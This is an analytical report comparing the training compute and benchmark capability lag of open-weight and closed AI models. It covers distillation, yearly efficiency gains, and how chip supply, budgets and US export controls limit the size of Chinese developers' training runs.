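
TIME reported that Llama 3.1 405B took about 16 months to match the capabilities of the first GPT-4. The compute lag was also 16 months, because the same release closed both gaps. DeepSeek-V3, released five months later, used less than a sixth of GPT-4's estimated compute, although the *2024 Impact Report* lists it alongside Llama as one of the first downloadable models comparable to GPT-4 in performance.

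In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026), Anson Ho writes that the training compute of open models hasn't fallen "super far behind the frontier, though the gap has grown". He writes that the gap in training compute between Chinese and American models has also grown, "though not dramatically so". The two comparisons overlap because many of the leading open developers are Chinese, but the second also includes closed Chinese models such as ByteDance's Doubao-pro. Epoch AI estimates that Doubao-pro was trained with 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than any Chinese open model with known token counts.

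The apparent growth in the gap depends on the starting date. The ratio of compute used in the largest closed run to that used in the largest open run rose tenfold between July 2024 and July 2025. But the July 2025 ratio was no higher than in December 2023 and about two thirds lower than in March 2023. July 2024 is an unusual baseline because Meta had just released its largest open model and closed developers had not yet moved to much larger clusters.

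Ho thinks Grok 3 and Grok 4 are probably inefficient for their size, so xAI's totals may overstate how much compute a frontier model needed in 2025. Without xAI, the largest figure for that year is a guess of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, about 4 times the figure for Llama 3.1 405B.

### How reliable are the closed figures?

Closed developers usually disclose neither parameter counts nor token counts, so the uncertainty in a compute ratio comes mostly from the closed model.

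The estimate of GPT-4's training compute is one of the better ones, because Epoch AI based it on the training hardware and duration. A forum commenter repeats a rumour that OpenAI used 25,000 A100s. At 40% utilization, those chips would do 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 78 days, and at 30% in 104 days. Both are plausible lengths for a large run, but OpenAI has not confirmed the number of chips.

The estimates for later OpenAI models are weaker and seem inconsistent. OpenAI charged 60 times as much per input token for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-5, which suggests that GPT-4.5 is a much larger model and probably used more training compute. Yet Epoch AI estimates 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4.5 and 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5. It inferred the GPT-4.5 figure from test scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average in its own checks. If GPT-4.5 actually used 2.2 times the estimate, or 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the ratio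 of its training compute to that of Llama 3.1 405B would rise from 1.7 to 3.7.

The same method can also overestimate. It gives 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GLM-4-Plus, a closed model that Z.ai released in 2024 under its earlier name, Zhipu. The 6ND formula gives 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for GLM-5, which Z.ai released in 2026. Z.ai may have used four fifths less training compute when it adopted sparser models, but it is also quite possible that GLM-4-Plus was more efficient than the models used to fit the curves.

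Epoch AI had no direct evidence of Claude Opus 4's training compute, so it started from a likely range of 1 to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It assumed that Anthropic had scaled up since then and estimated 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Opus 4. Its May 2026 data no longer include a compute figure for Opus 4.

Epoch AI labels its training compute estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 "Speculative". Even if xAI used only a third of the estimated compute, Grok 4's training run would still have used more than four times as much as Llama 3.1 405B's. The comparison with GPT-5 has much less room for error, because if OpenAI used half the estimated compute, Llama's run was larger than GPT-5's.

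### The largest closed run or the most capable closed model

The largest closed run of summer 2025 was xAI's Grok 4, released in July, and the most capable closed model was OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August. Grok 4's estimated training compute is 7.6 times higher than GPT-5's, but it scores 147.4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), compared with 150.0 for GPT-5. The error ranges of the scores overlap, but nothing suggests that Grok 4's extra compute made it a better model.

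The same split existed among open models, between Llama 3.1 405B and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. Each combination gives a different compute ratio for August 2025:

| | Largest open run (Llama 3.1 405B) | Most capable open model (Qwen3-235B) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest closed run (Grok 4) | 13 | 104 |
| Most capable closed model (GPT-5) | 1.7 | 14 |

An analyst can describe the same month as near parity or as a hundredfold gap. Both extremes compare the largest run on one side with the most capable model on the other. The two like-for-like comparisons give gaps of 13-fold and 14-fold.

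Those two ratios rose for opposite reasons. The largest closed training run grew tenfold after July 2024, while the largest open one stayed about the same size. The ratio between the most capable models rose mostly because open developers used less compute. In July 2024, the estimated training compute of Llama 3.1 405B was about the same as that of the leading closed models, GPT-4o (3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP). By August 2025, the compute used to train the strongest open model had fallen by a factor of 8, while GPT-5's was only 1.7 times GPT-4o's.

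The change came early in that period. On Ho's figures, the ratio had already reached 10 when DeepSeek-R1 was released in January 2025. Ho compares 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for R1 with a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for OpenAI's o1, the reasoning model R1 was built to rival. The o1 figure assumes that OpenAI started from GPT-4o and used relatively little compute for post-training.

Open models trailed closed ones by less in performance than in compute, where the gap was a factor of 10 or 14. The best open models were an average of four months behind on the ECI in early 2026, according to Epoch AI.

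Open models can trail closed ones in compute even within one company. Epoch AI estimates that Alibaba trained its closed Qwen3-Max with 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about three times as much as its open Qwen3-235B. Qwen3-Max still has a slightly lower ECI score, 144.9 against 145.8, probably because the version of Qwen3-235B tested reasons at length before answering and the version of Qwen3-Max doesn't.

The compute ratio between the largest open and closed training runs is the better measure of who can carry out the biggest run. The ratio between the most capable open and closed models is more useful for judging how much compute it takes to compete at the frontier, but it is harder to keep up to date because it requires a compute estimate for whichever closed model currently leads.

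### No estimates for the closed models of 2026

Epoch AI's May 2026 data include training compute figures for several open models, such as Kimi K2.5, but none for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are closed models from the same period. The closed models that have led since then, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, also appear to have no public estimates.

*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), a study of the energy limits on computation, assumes that a frontier training run in 2026 uses about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That would be 8 times the compute used for Llama 3.1 405B and 12 to 31 times that used for Kimi K3. But it is lower than the estimates for both Grok 3 and Grok 4, so it can't represent the largest closed run.

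Extrapolating from Grok 4 gives much higher numbers. If compute grew fivefold a year, the largest closed run would have reached 3.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP by October 2026, about 100 times the open record. At the 3.5-fold annual growth that *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* fits to models since 2012, the ratio would be about 60. No public estimate confirms a run of either size, and developers may have put much of their new computing capacity into other work, such as experiments and running models for customers.

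The ratio could also fall suddenly without any new training. If xAI published Grok 3's weights, the ratio to Grok 4 would drop from 13 to 1.4 or less.

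## How open models stay close in capability with less training compute

In most studies, the best open models match closed ones on tests after four to ten months, although the gap in training compute has recently been at least tenfold. Open developers keep up partly because reaching a given level of performance takes less compute each year. They can also copy methods and train on the outputs of stronger models. Some of the apparent closeness comes from the choice of tests.

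### Epoch AI's two estimates

Capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of test performance and an open-weights model matching it. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the lag had averaged 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. It drew one line through the record ECI scores of closed models and another through those of open models, then averaged the horizontal distance between them. It treated two models as level if the difference in their scores was not statistically significant, so DeepSeek-V2's score of 125 was close enough to GPT-4's 126 to count as catching up, about 14 months later. At times there was no lag. For example, Llama 3.1 405B was on par with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

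Using a different method, Epoch AI found that open models lagged the leading model by an average of four months from January to May 2026. For each day, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that date.

To decide what counts as significantly better, Epoch AI used bootstrapping, recalculating every model's ECI from many random redraws of its benchmark results. It counted an open model as having caught up if the model scored higher than the older leading model in at least 5% of the redraws. Comparing the two models within the same redraw matters because their errors are partly shared. The top models' error ranges all extend about eight points above their central scores, probably because a redraw that raises one model's score tends to raise the others. Checking only whether the ranges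 overlap would make almost all recent models look equal.

The 5% rule is generous to open models because it lets them match a closed model that is probably better. If the open model's central score has to be higher, the average lag grows to six months. On 28 May 2026, the best open model was Kimi K2.6, with a score of 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 when it came out on 18 November 2025. The lag on 28 May was therefore at least 6.3 months under the stricter rule, whereas a two-point difference can count as a tie under the 5% rule.

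The gap in points doesn't depend on either rule. It averaged 8 points in early 2026, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, but it changed with every release. It was 7.7 points at the start of January, 6.0 after Kimi K2.5 came out, 9.5 after GPT-5.4 Pro in March and 6.1 after Kimi K2.6 in April. Three days later, GPT-5.5 Pro raised it to 7.8. Comparisons made on the day of an open release will usually make the gap look small.

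The increase from three to four months is weak evidence that open models are falling behind, because the two estimates average over different things and the interval for the first estimate includes four months.

### Longer and shorter lags from other tests

A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months behind on tests with private ones. For each benchmark, it set threshold scores, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model reaching each threshold and the first open model doing so. OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024 that DeepSeek-R1 passed in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months for each. About 110 such measurements suggest that the lag was shortest around the release of R1 and has grown since, on both kinds of test.

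The most likely reason for the difference is that open developers tune their models more heavily to public benchmarks or fail to remove test questions from their training data. But the figure from private tests may be somewhat too high. Some testers run open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and those companies' software sometimes degrades the models. OpenAI has also had access to part of FrontierMath, one of the private tests, which could have raised its scores.

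In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) estimates that open models lag by about six months and considers the gap steady. Although he builds open models at the Allen Institute for AI, he thinks popular composite scores overstate their abilities. In his view, the leading American developers have a better sense of which abilities matter in practice, and public benchmarks are easier to overfit. He expects open models to stay closest in coding, where developers can train on public code and check answers automatically.

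By contrast, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, find that open models catch up with closed ones in about half the time in each new era. They divide the period since 2022 into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents, and average scores on a few benchmarks typical of each. In the first era, Llama 3.1 405B overtook GPT-3.5 Turbo about 17 months after OpenAI opened that model to developers. In the second, the May 2025 update of DeepSeek-R1 caught up with o1-preview after 8.5 months. In the third, Kimi K2.6 passed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months.

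This trend has only three points, and the last one depends on which closed model is the starting point. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 less than three weeks after Opus 4.5, and it scored higher on the same benchmarks. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 passed it six months later, so measured from GPT-5.2, the catch-up time fell by less than a third from the previous era. Opus 4.5 also scores 149.9 on the ECI, well below Gemini 3 Pro, which was already out.

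Cloutier and colleagues also report that Kimi K3 scores higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on their agent tests, but they prefer Fable for their daily work. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better products and largely to the limits of benchmarks.

Cybersecurity tests show a lag in the middle of the range. The lag gives defenders time to prepare before anyone can run an equally capable model without its developer's safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks that they had to attack from start to finish. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier, but on the networks it was only as good as one released almost seven months earlier.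 DeepSeek-V4-Pro did worse on the networks than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model in cybersecurity. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such tests.

The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research found a similar lag of 5.7 months, based on 291 tasks. Since 2024, the length of task that the best models can handle has also doubled every 5.7 months, so open models can handle tasks about half as long. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model can exploit software weaknesses, into a cyber version of the ECI. On that index, Anthropic's closed Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend. AISI cautions that its own results don't predict whether open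 models will match that jump.

The longest lag comes from the board game Risk. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026) pitted teams of two Kimi players against pairs of older closed models, with limited time for each turn. Kimi K2.6 was somewhat weaker than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is 10 to 13 months older. However, GPT-5.1 beat newer OpenAI models in the same setting, so the game seems to reward speed as well as general ability.

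| Measurement | Tests | What counts as catching up | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | ECI | No significant difference in score | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, early 2026 | ECI | Higher score in at least 5% of redraws | 4 months |
| The same, stricter rule | ECI | Higher central score | 6 months |
| Analysis of 17 benchmarks | Public questions | Reaching the same threshold | 4 to 6 months |
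| Analysis of 17 benchmarks | Private questions | Reaching the same threshold | 8 to 10 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues, agent era | Agent benchmarks | Passing Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 | 4.8 or 6 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Cyber tasks and simulated networks | Similar results | 4 to 7 months |
| *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* | Games of Risk | Roughly level play | 10 to 13 months |

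Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests and the rule for deciding when an open model has caught up. Kimi K2.6 is less than five months behind on the agent benchmarks but at least ten months behind at Risk. Using private questions adds about four months to the lag, and Epoch AI's stricter rule adds two. Timing also matters, because Epoch AI's 2026 estimate includes the weeks between open releases, when the lag grows daily, while the other methods stop counting when an open model arrives.

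All of these methods also count from a closed model's release, although its developer may have had it for much longer. According to Cloutier and colleagues, GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it.

### Ho's test for what can offset a compute deficit

Anson Ho of Epoch AI asks whether developers with a tenth of the compute can make up the difference through greater efficiency. He argues that a technique narrows the gap only if it helps compute-poor developers more than compute-rich ones. A new method that halves the compute both need would leave a tenfold gap unchanged. He counts all of a company's compute, including what it uses for experiments and serving users. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

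Developers with little compute could invent better algorithms, but Ho concludes that richer developers probably have the advantage. A shortage of compute gives a developer reason to take risks on efficient designs, and a failed experiment wastes less compute when training runs are smaller. DeepSeek, for example, developed the reinforcement learning method GRPO and a form of attention that needs less memory. But finding better algorithms takes many experiments, which also need compute, and some methods save more at larger scale. Ho adds that the richest companies can hire the best researchers. He estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Scaling laws, reasoning models and language models based on the Transformer all came from OpenAI and Google.

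Developers can copy a model quickly and with less compute than the original used. Academic researchers came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months, though they knew little about how it worked. Their system scored 80.3% on one measure of accuracy, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90.2%, and used about half the compute by Ho's estimate. Several developers also released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1.

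Even a perfect copy takes months to train, though, and the leader keeps improving in the meantime. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so copying hasn't removed their need to experiment. Closed developers can copy too, and more easily when their rivals publish weights and technical reports. Ho therefore doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold compute deficit.

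### Training on a stronger model's outputs

The remaining option in Ho's analysis is distillation, used loosely to mean training a weaker model on answers generated by a stronger one. A developer with little compute gets data that reflects the stronger model's abilities without having to train that model. This favours developers who are behind, because the developer of the strongest model has no better model to learn from.

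DeepSeek distilled R1 into several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. The scores below, which Ho lists, are for a mathematics contest (AIME), a set of competition problems (MATH) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37B | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32B | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
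| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14B | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7B | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5B | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, or some 4 billion tokens. Training the 32-billion-parameter model on them took 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP by the 6ND approximation, around 0.02% of what Alibaba had used to pre-train it. Ho found that distilled models needed several times less pre-training compute than ordinary models to reach the same score on GPQA, and orders of magnitude less on MATH.

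Such a large difference between two tests suggests that the savings apply only to some skills. The smallest model keeps 86% of R1's score on MATH, but on GPQA it is not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The largest model saves no training compute compared with R1, its teacher, because its base model, Qwen2.5-32B, and R1 each took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The 14-billion-parameter model took less than half as much and keeps 97% of R1's score on MATH and 83% on GPQA.

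Ho looks for broader evidence in Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens, so it used a sixth of the pre-training compute. Distillation was only one part of the training, so Ho treats the factor of six as an upper limit on its contribution.

Ho infers from the speed of OpenAI's mini models that they probably have several times fewer parameters than the full models they were distilled from, though OpenAI hasn't published their sizes. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. On the ECI, GPT-5.4 mini scores 7.4 points below GPT-5.4, close to the average gap between open and closed models. A closed developer thus seems to lose about as much capability by shrinking its own model as open developers lose by training with less compute.

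Open developers may already be distilling closed models on a large scale. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on outputs from its Claude models. If MiniMax collected 10 million exchanges of about 10,000 tokens each, it obtained about 100 billion tokens, roughly 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to distill R1. Closed developers could prevent this by offering their strongest models only to selected customers.

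Ho guesses that distillation reduces a tenfold compute gap severalfold but doesn't close it. Considering all three approaches together, he concludes that developers with less compute probably can't fully make up for a tenfold deficit, though he calls the evidence limited and says a breakthrough could change this. The lag studies are consistent with his view, since open models have stayed close to the leaders without overtaking them.

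### Sparsity, reinforcement learning and tuning to benchmarks

Mixtures of experts explain much of the drop in open training compute after Llama 3.1 405B, but they don't give open developers a lasting advantage. Google had already described its closed Gemini 1.5 Pro as a mixture of experts in February 2024. They also can't explain the whole drop, since Qwen2.5-72B, a dense model, outperformed Llama 3.1 405B with much less training compute.

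Reinforcement learning produced the largest improvement for the least extra training. DeepSeek used it to turn V3 into R1, which has an ECI score seven points higher but needs more compute per answer. OpenAI had introduced the method only four months earlier, so R1 also shows how much a developer can gain by quickly copying a technique while it is still new and needs little compute.

The growth of reinforcement learning may favour developers with more compute. Lambert expects distillation from closed models to matter less, because models increasingly learn from their own attempts at tasks. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot trained nine teacher models of its own for Kimi K3, covering three fields at three levels of reasoning effort, and then distilled them into one model. A developer that relies on its own teachers needs compute to train them.

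Tuning an open model to popular benchmarks reduces the measured lag without making the model equally good at other work. This could explain most of the four-month difference between the public and private results. Lambert mentions complaints that Alibaba had tuned Qwen 3.5 to benchmarks, although he thinks faulty software may explain some of its odd behaviour. Closed developers also tune to benchmarks, so the practice reduces the measured lag only if open developers do it more.

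### Three estimates of yearly efficiency gains

If the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of E each year, a developer with 1/R of the original compute can reach that level after

L = log R / log E

years. Estimates of E range from 3 to 60 because they measure different quantities.

| Estimate | Quantity measured | Fall per year | Time to offset a tenfold deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
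| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training compute for equally accurate text prediction, 2012 to 2023 | About 3 times | 25 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Training compute for the same ECI, from a fitted model | About 6 times | 15 months |
| Record-low compute, median | Least compute yet used to reach a given score, 2023 to 2025 | 16 times | 10 months |
| Record-low compute, weighted average | The same | About 60 times | 7 months |

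The lowest estimate covers only pre-training, so it misses improvements from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The 2025 estimate includes them because it starts from benchmark scores. Ho and colleagues assumed that a model's capability equals k × log(compute) + b, where k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the methods, and measured how b rises over time. They estimated k from only 12 Llama models, and the result is very sensitive to k. They also left out models they knew to be distilled, which excludes one of the main ways to catch up with less compute.

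The highest estimates come from a simpler calculation. For each of several scores on Artificial Analysis's index, an analyst plotted the successive models that reached it with less compute than any before. The compute needed to reach a given score fell by a median factor of 16 a year, or close to 60 when the results are averaged by the analyst's confidence in each. These figures include distillation and every other advantage of being released later. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, which was distilled from larger Qwen3 models, came out seven months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with about a twelfth of the compute.

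Any model whose compute is badly underestimated can set a false record low. Newer models also tend to reason at length, which raises scores but uses more compute per answer. Leaving out Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which probably used compute inefficiently, lowers the average to 44 but hardly changes the median. The analyst's overall estimate is 20 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

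Recent open models have caught up at a similar pace. Kimi K2.6 scored above GPT-5 about eight and a half months after GPT-5's release. If K2.6 took only the 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP estimated for K2.5, it used an eleventh of the compute speculatively estimated for GPT-5. At that rate, the compute needed to reach similar capability falls by a factor of 32 a year. If further training added 50% to K2.6's compute, the factor is 18.

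The faster estimates therefore fit the observed lags better, although they are based partly on the same open models and similar benchmarks. They describe how quickly the compute needed to reach a known capability falls. A developer trying to be the first to reach a new level has no stronger model to learn from, so the slower estimates are a better guide to what it can gain from improved methods.

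### Moonshot's argument for larger models

*Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* summarises Moonshot's argument that open models will fall further behind unless pre-training grows. Moonshot predicts that open developers' results will converge as they apply increasingly refined post-training to base models of similar size, and that closed developers that also scale up pre-training will then pull away.

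K3 combined larger scale with better methods. Moonshot AI reports that its new design, data and training methods made scaling about 2.5 times as efficient as for Kimi K2, released a year earlier. That is close to the threefold yearly gain estimated for pre-training. K3 also took 3.2 to 8.3 times as much pre-training compute as K2, depending on its undisclosed token count. If the efficiency gain means that K2's methods would have needed 2.5 times as much compute for the same result, K3 is equivalent to a K2 trained with 8 to 21 times the compute K2 actually used. On a logarithmic scale, 56 to 70% of that increase comes from extra compute and the rest from efficiency.

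The lag data don't yet show the divergence that Moonshot predicts. In Epoch AI's data, the best open score on the ECI rose by 5.1 points between the start of January and late April 2026, and the best closed score rose by 5.2. K2.6 gained 3.4 points over K2.5 in less than three months and GLM-5.1 gained 3.3 over GLM-5 in two, apparently from further post-training on the same base models. But K2.6 and GLM-5.1 ended up less than two points apart, as Moonshot's argument about convergence would suggest, and the growing lag on private tests since early 2025 supports its forecast. AISI's finding of a shrinking lag in cybersecurity is evidence against it.

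The effect of scale may depend on the task. The largest *K2-Horizon* model has less than a quarter of K3's active parameters, yet it ranked first or second among the open models its developers compared on most agent and coding benchmarks. It did much worse on expert-level science and on the share of factual questions it answered correctly. Ho says OpenAI's mini models also tend to struggle with factual recall. Open developers could therefore keep pace in coding and agent work with modest training runs while falling further behind on tasks that require broad knowledge.

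## What limits the size of an open developer's training run

A developer that wants a larger training run needs more chips, faster chips, higher utilization or more time, because compute is the product of these four factors.

Small Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai are short of both money and chips. Alibaba can afford far more chips than US export controls let it buy. Meta and Nvidia have neither problem, so they largely choose the size of their open runs.

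### How long a run can usefully last

A developer can increase training compute without extra chips by training for longer, but a longer run ties it to the methods and hardware available at the start. Epoch AI estimates that if a run would take more than about nine months, the developer would do better to start later.

A simple version of the argument reproduces the estimate. Suppose a developer has a fixed release date and is choosing how many years before it, L, to start training. If hardware and methods together improve by a factor of G a year, starting a year earlier divides the value of each chip-hour by G. The value of the whole run is then proportional to

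L × G^(−L)

which is highest when L = 1 / ln G. Epoch AI combines the threefold yearly gain from better algorithms with a 1.35-fold yearly gain in computing per dollar. G is therefore 4.05 and L is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. The 90% interval runs from 6.1 to 14.2 months, in large part because the pace of algorithmic progress is so uncertain.

Training times for frontier language models have grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020, and Epoch AI expects them to reach the limit around May 2027. Longer runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so compute would then grow more slowly unless developers added chips faster.

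The open runs with published durations are much shorter than the limit. DeepSeek-V3's pre-training took 54 days. If DeepSeek had run the same cluster for 8.6 months, it would have used 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly five times as much but less than half of Llama 3.1 405B's total. A developer that can't get newer chips has less reason to wait for them, and with only algorithmic progress in the formula, the best length rises to 10.9 months.

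Competition gives developers a reason to shorten training runs. Moonshot usually puts out a major release every six months, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. A nine-month run would break that schedule and tie up chips that could otherwise run experiments or serve users.

### The chips, days and dollars for 10²⁶ FLOP

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would use about 2.6 times as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B. Nvidia's H100, H800 and H200 all have a 16-bit peak of about 989 trillion FLOP per second. For Chinese developers, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume a utilization of 15 to 35% in pre-training and a rent of 1.50 to 3 dollars per chip-hour. DeepSeek-V3's utilization was near the top of that range. At 35%, the run needs

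10²⁶ / (989 × 10¹² × 0.35 × 3,600) = 80 million chip-hours

| Utilization | Chip-hours | Chips for a 90-day run | Chips for an 8.6-month run | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 80 million | 37,000 | 13,000 | $120 million to $241 million |
| 25% | 112 million | 52,000 | 18,000 | $168 million to $337 million |
| 15% | 187 million | 87,000 | 30,000 | $281 million to $562 million |

The rental prices are for 2024 and 2025, and a chip shortage could have raised them since. Training with 8-bit numbers could cut the chip-hours by up to half.

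DeepSeek would need four and a half years to do 10²⁶ FLOP on the cluster it used for V3. Several larger Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s by November 2026, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. At 35% utilization, that many H200s would take 11 months to do 10²⁶ FLOP, somewhat longer than Epoch AI's limit on the length of a training run.

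The best public indication of how much Moonshot can spend on compute is a $150 million agreement to use Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, which The Business Times says the company scrapped. At $2 an hour, the same money would rent 75 million H100-hours, enough for 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 35% utilization. Moonshot could therefore apparently afford a training run of roughly this size if it used the chips for nothing else.

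### Why most research compute goes to experiments

No developer can spend all its compute on one run. Denain and Wu estimated the share of research compute that two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent on final training runs. Both companies publish most of their models and disclosed their research compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

Denain and Wu converted the estimated training FLOP of each released model into dollars with the method above. They counted models released one quarter after the spending period, because a company pays for research before a model comes out. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with random values for utilization, rent and any uncertain FLOP totals. OpenAI's figures come from an earlier Epoch AI study.

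| Company | Spending period | Research compute | Share for final runs | Cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | About $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | About $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | About $27 million |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model that cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, but that figure is too low because the research spending still includes work on Hailuo. Z.ai's total leaves out hardware that the company owns. Denain and Wu give two ranges for utilization in reinforcement learning, 5 to 20% in the main text and 1 to 10% in the appendix, so that part of the cost is hard to estimate.

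The rest of the money pays for experiments at various scales, synthetic data and models that are never released. Experiments are expensive because a method that works in a small model may not work in a large one, so developers have to test it at increasing sizes. Experiments also waste more chip time than final runs do, through failed jobs, debugging and waiting. Final runs therefore probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending.

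A company that follows others should need fewer experiments, because it can learn what works from those ahead of it. MiniMax's higher share fits this, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to draw a conclusion.

Because the research compute budget is split between final runs and other work, a 10²⁶ FLOP run is much harder to afford than its rental cost alone suggests. At 35% utilization, the run would have cost between 56% and 111% of Z.ai's research compute budget for a year. If Z.ai kept final runs at 12.3% of that budget, it would need to spend 1 to 2 billion dollars a year on research compute. It could instead spend a larger share on one run, but it would then do less testing beforehand and lose more money if the run failed.

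Anthropic's total compute spending in 2025, which covers more than research, was over ten times that of MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI spent even more.

### Spending by larger developers

Alibaba's capital spending was 50.5 billion yuan, or 7.6 billion dollars, in the three months to September 2026, according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*. Renting the compute for a 10²⁶ FLOP run at 35% utilization would cost about 2 to 3% of that. Alibaba is now spending faster than it had planned. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee in April that the company planned to invest over 53 billion dollars in AI over three years, or about 4.4 billion a quarter.

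Chan put the combined 2026 spending plans of Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft at $650 billion. Meta could have trained an open model with 10²⁶ FLOP two years ago. The 16,384 H100s it used for Llama 3.1 405B would have taken just under six months at the speed Meta reported. Nvidia designs the chips that other developers compete for.

Figures for Mistral and Xiaomi are harder to find. Epoch AI's estimate for Mistral Large 2 implies that Mistral had access to about 7,000 H100s for three months, assuming 40% utilization. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* finds no usable evidence of what hardware was used to train more than 40% of the models it examined, although nearly every major developer uses Nvidia chips.

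### How export controls affect a run

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. The controls limit how many chips Chinese developers can get, how fast those chips are and how quickly they exchange data.

Training on slower chips costs more because a run needs more chips or more time. The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, has about 15% of the H100's 16-bit speed, so the 90-day run above would take about 250,000 H20s. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimates that Chinese developers could use the much faster H200 to build clusters that perform about as well as the best American ones, but that training would cost roughly 50% more.

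Slower connections between chips reduce utilization, which is partly why Denain and Wu assume a lower utilization range for the H800 than Epoch AI's usual one. If utilization fell from 40% to 15%, a developer would need 2.7 times as many chips for the same run. DeepSeek's scheduling system avoided most of this loss for V3.

### H200s that Chinese developers can't use

Since January 2026, US officials have considered applications to sell H200s to China case by case. The conditions include independent testing, a 25% tariff and a cap on shipments at half the volume sold to US customers for domestic use, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). The H20 is also available under licence, but the newer Blackwell and Rubin chips are not, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*.

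The US approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, but China then restricted imports to encourage the use of domestic chips. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that when the first deliveries under Chinese import licences arrived in August, most of each buyer's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. Each allowance was thought to be up to 100,000 chips, enough for a 10²⁶ FLOP run in about five weeks.

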